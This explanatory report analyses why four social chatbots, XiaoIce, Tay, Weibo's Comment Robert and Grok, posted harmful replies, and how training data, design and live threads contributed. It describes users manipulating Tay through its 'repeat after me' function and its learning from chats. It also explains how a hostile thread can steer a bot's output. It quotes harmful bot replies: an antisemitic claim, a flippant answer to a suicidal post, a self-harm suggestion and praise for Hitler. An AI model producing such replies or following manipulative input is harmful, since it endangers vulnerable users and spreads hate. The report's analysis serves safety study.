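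*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version. That version took its pairs from social networks, forums and news comments, and from XiaoIce's own chats, which had supplied more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. For each message, the system retrieved up to 400 stored replies. It added up to 20 from a neural network trained on the same pairs, plus sentences from lectures and news reports, and then ranked all the candidates. About 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. A reply that a user had provoked could therefore be stored and reused later, if it passed the filters for inappropriate content and personal information.

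Many of the complaints in 2014 were about the number of comments. After users objected to spam-like comments under popular posts, the XiaoIce account announced that the bot would talk only to friends and followers, only where the account holder had tagged it, and not much faster than a person. These limits failed because people kept tagging it. When Zhou Hongyi, the head of the software company 360, complained that XiaoIce was filling Weibo with flirting and nonsense, the bot wrote about a third of the more than 64,000 comments under his post. Cleaner training data would not have prevented this, because XiaoIce answered every comment that mentioned it.

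XiaoIce's flirting is harder to explain. When one user wrote that she was off to take a shower, the bot replied with a suggestive joke. It may have reused a reply that someone had posted on a social network. But Microsoft had also modelled the bot on a 16-year-old girl, and the later version kept only stored replies that suited its persona, by then an 18-year-old. The developers judged success by how long people kept chatting, which averaged 23 turns per conversation. Either the persona or this measure of success could have favoured flirtatious replies, even if few people in the corpus flirted.

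XiaoIce also swore when asked about the head of Tencent, answering "Grass Mud Horse", a Chinese pun on an obscenity. The question contained no swearing, so the phrase must have come from stored text. Microsoft staff may have written that text rather than a user, because the later system also had replies written by staff, and Microsoft had just fallen out with Tencent. When asked to name past Chinese leaders or the country's Nobel Peace Prize winner, XiaoIce replied that it had no idea. The journalist suspected that a filter was responsible.

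### Tay and its attackers

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, with the persona of a young American woman. The company said it had built Tay mainly from filtered, anonymised public data and from material written by staff, including improvisational comedians. It did not publish the corpus, so nobody outside Microsoft knows how much of it was tweets and replies.

Tay also took in what people wrote to it. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Users exploited this almost at once. Ethics Unwrapped's *IA y confianza* (2025), a Spanish-language teaching case from the University of Texas, describes how a user tweeted that Jews had probably carried out the September 11 attacks and Tay soon tweeted the claim as fact. Tay also had a "repeat after me" function,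 which let people dictate its tweets.

Microsoft deleted Tay's worst tweets and then took it offline less than 16 hours after launch. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That is about 100 tweets a minute, far too many for staff to check before they appeared.

In a statement to eWeek, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised two days after Tay's launch (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). He said that attackers had exploited a vulnerability, and that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Microsoft thus accepted some blame for Tay's design, but none for its original training data.

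This explanation is clearly right for the dictated tweets, because a program with no training data could repeat a sentence on request. The tweet about September 11 is more ambiguous, because the user supplied the claim but Tay dropped the word "probably". A model can learn to agree like this from a corpus in which people mostly reply to posts they agree with.

eWeek also describes Tay moving on from parroting to offensive conversations of its own. These could have come from the original corpus, from messages Tay had absorbed since the launch, or from the conversation under way. To tell these apart, Microsoft could have sent the same harmless messages to a fresh copy of Tay and to the copy it had taken offline. Offensive replies from both would point to the original corpus, and offensive replies from the second alone would point to what users had taught it. Microsoft does not appear to have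 published such a test.

Tay is therefore weak evidence about what a chatbot learns from a fixed corpus. The tweets people still quote are also among the worst of its 96,000, and users deliberately provoked many of them. Henderson and colleagues' experiment is much more informative, because their networks learned offensive language from a fixed set of Twitter conversations, with no attackers.

### Comment Robert and what Weibo has disclosed

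Weibo launched Comment Robert, a bot based on a large language model, in early December 2023. It comments on users' posts without being asked, and some users wondered why a verified account with many followers had suddenly replied to them.

Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI 'Comment Robot' to boost engagement* summarises a question-and-answer post from 24 January 2024 in which Weibo apologised for offending people. Weibo said it wanted to encourage ordinary users to post more and would train the bot only on publicly available data. It admitted that the bot might write offensive comments while the model was being trained, and said users' feedback would help improve it.

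Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) report in *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* that Weibo used a large amount of text from its own platform to train Comment Robert, citing an interview with the company's AI team. Weibo does not appear to have disclosed which posts it used, how it filtered them, or whether it paired them with their comments for training. So Comment Robert could be a direct successor to the Weibo chatbots of the 2010s, or a general language model with some Weibo text added.

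### What Comment Robert's "victims" collected

Users send screenshots of the bot's worst and funniest comments to the Robert Victims Alliance, a Weibo account with a community of more than 390,000 members. One user wrote that they would be in their grave by the time anyone read the post, and the bot replied, "Good good good." When another user posted that someone had confiscated their blades, an early version of the bot suggested another means of self-harm.

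The first reply is dangerous only because of the post above it. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a study of 3,946 exchanges that the account published between 31 January and 31 December 2024. The toxicity-scoring service Perspective API gave the bot's replies low average scores for toxicity and insults. But when the researchers read exchanges that had upset users, they found jokes that endorsed despair, as well as exaggerated praise that came across as mockery. They also found many exchanges in which the user's mood seemed to improve after the bot replied.

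*Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Trolls?* (Sun and Fichman, 2025) analysed 716 exchanges in which users felt the bot was trolling them. Its most common tactic was to derail the conversation, and the tone of the comments was mostly positive. Both studies used the Robert Victims Alliance, so they don't confirm each other independently. People have little reason to submit an ordinary reply there, so the studies are good evidence of how the bot can cause harm, but not of how often it does.

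A larger dataset has roughly the opposite bias. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dataset of Interactions Between Weibo Users and Platform-Empowered LLM Agent*, released 557,645 interactions from 304,400 users over 17 months. Each involves a post that mentions the bot, so most of these users presumably wanted an answer. Anyone could count the harmful replies in a random sample, but the sample would have to be large. If 3,000 randomly chosen replies contained no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level, which would mean about 560 harmful replies in this dataset.

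Some of the faults must come from training. When one user mourned a team leader, the bot replied that its own family and colleagues were in heaven too. The post mentioned no family, so that detail must have come from something the bot had learned. But it could have learned this from almost any text by people with families, so the reply doesn't show that Weibo comments were responsible.

*When AI Joins the Thread* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2027) found subtle differences in the style of the bot's replies to men and women. The bot may have learned a bias in training, or it may be matching differences in how the users write.

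### Evidence that the bot's comments attract others

Other research on Comment Robert is more favourable. In *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov (2025) studied how other users respond when the bot comments on a post. They collected more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users from January 2024 and focused on the first time each user mentioned the bot. The bot could answer only about 40% of these posts, so they compared the posts it answered with those it did not. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) reports that posts with a bot comment received 23% more comments and 11% more likes.

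The bot might have chosen posts that would have been popular anyway. The researchers adjusted for differences between users and posts, and the result held when they counted only posts where the bot commented first. They also used the fact that the bot was less likely to answer when many people mentioned it within about a minute, which has little to do with the quality of any one post. This check also showed a positive effect, but its estimate of more than ten times as many comments is hard to believe, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

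They then ran an experiment in which 348 active Weibo users saw posts with a bot comment, a human comment or no comment. People were more willing to engage with a post if it had a comment from either a bot or a human. Gies College of Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users 'socialize', but do they work?* (2025) reports no significant difference between the two. However, 348 participants may be too few to detect a small difference, and the experiment measured what people expected to do rather than what they did.

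These results are compatible with the complaints. The users in the main study had tagged the bot, whereas many of the "victims" had not. Likes and comments also don't measure harm, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the bot's provocative replies to sensitive posts prompted further discussion. Relevant replies attracted more engagement, but two experts who labelled 400 of the bot's replies judged 278 (about 70%) highly relevant.

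In one of the study's examples, a user asked which album would win Album of the Year at that year's Grammys, and the bot suggested *Certified Lover Boy*, which came out in 2021. Nothing in the user's post explains the error, so the bot had probably learned the answer from old text.

The bot's comments also failed to achieve Weibo's main aim. Users who received one later wrote more posts involving the bot, but did not post more overall.

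Some people object to the bot whatever it writes, so better training data would not satisfy them. After the first complaints, Weibo changed its policy so that the bot would interact only with its followers, but users reported that it could still comment on their posts after they had blocked it. Similar complaints continued in 2026. TMTPost's *为了在评论区里找个活人，人类对AI宣战了* ("To find a living person in the comments, humans have declared war on AI", 2026) opens with the comedian Pang Bo searching Weibo's settings for a way to deal with an AI account that had long pestered him.

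### Grok's instructions in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok is a general language model that xAI may also train on public X posts. When users mention it on X, it receives their posts along with xAI's instructions.

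xAI blamed an update to the software that feeds the model, as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) records. For 16 hours, outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that the code contained an old instruction, which led Grok to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering. xAI removed the code and promised to publish the new instructions.

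xAI also stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is harder to accept. An instruction to match a post's tone can produce praise for Hitler only if the model is able and willing to write it, and both depend on training. In one widely reported exchange, a user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with a hateful post, and Grok named Hitler. The question did not name him, so Grok was doing more than repeating the user's words.

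xAI had an interest in this explanation, since it can replace an instruction in minutes but might need months to retrain a model. Elon Musk had also promoted an update to Grok a few days earlier, outside the 16-hour period. A fair test would give the same model the same posts with and without the old instruction, then repeat this with another company's model. If only Grok praised Hitler, its training would be part of the cause. xAI's account is still the best evidence available, and the instruction was probably necessary to produce the posts, but xAI has not shown that it was sufficient.

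### How a thread can act like a corpus

A language model writes text that fits what comes before it. If it receives a post followed by six replies that mock some group, another mocking reply fits the pattern, especially if its instructions are to match the tone. The six replies then work much like training pairs, although they don't change the model's parameters and their effect ends when the model moves on to another thread.

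Other faults of pair data can also affect a bot that reads threads in the same way. A thread may refer to a photo or private joke that isn't in the model's input. It also shows only the views of people who chose to reply, so it misrepresents what people think, whether a bot reads it or a model is trained on it.

Live input is also much easier to manipulate than a training corpus. Attackers would have to get about 45,000 pairs past the filters to make up 1% of a corpus the size of STC, but they need only ten posts to make up half the replies in a thread that already has ten.

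Cleaning the training data therefore does little to protect a bot from a hostile thread. Its developers can limit how much of the thread it receives, tell it not to copy the thread's tone, and check each reply together with the post before publishing it. The first two measures don't correct faults learned in training. Checking replies can catch both those faults and ones picked up from the thread, but only if the checker recognises replies such as "Good good good" as dangerous in context.

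The table gives the most likely cause of each main complaint about the four bots.

| Bot | Complaint | Likely cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce, 2014 | Flooded comment sections | Design: it answered every mention | Strong |
| XiaoIce, 2014 | Flirted and swore | Stored replies, persona or staff-written text | Weak: nobody has separated these |
| Tay, 2016 | Repeated abuse that users dictated | Live input and the "repeat after me" function | Strong |
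| Tay, 2016 | Wrote abuse of its own | Live input, perhaps with some influence from the corpus | Weak: no published test or corpus |
| Comment Robert, since 2023 | Made light of death and self-harm | Training that left it poor at judging context | Moderate for training in general, weak for Weibo pairs |
| Comment Robert, since 2023 | Commented where nobody wanted it | Design: it comments uninvited | Strong |
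| Grok, July 2025 | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies | Instruction to mirror X posts, combined with what the model had learned | Moderate for the instruction, which rests on xAI's account; weak for the role of training |
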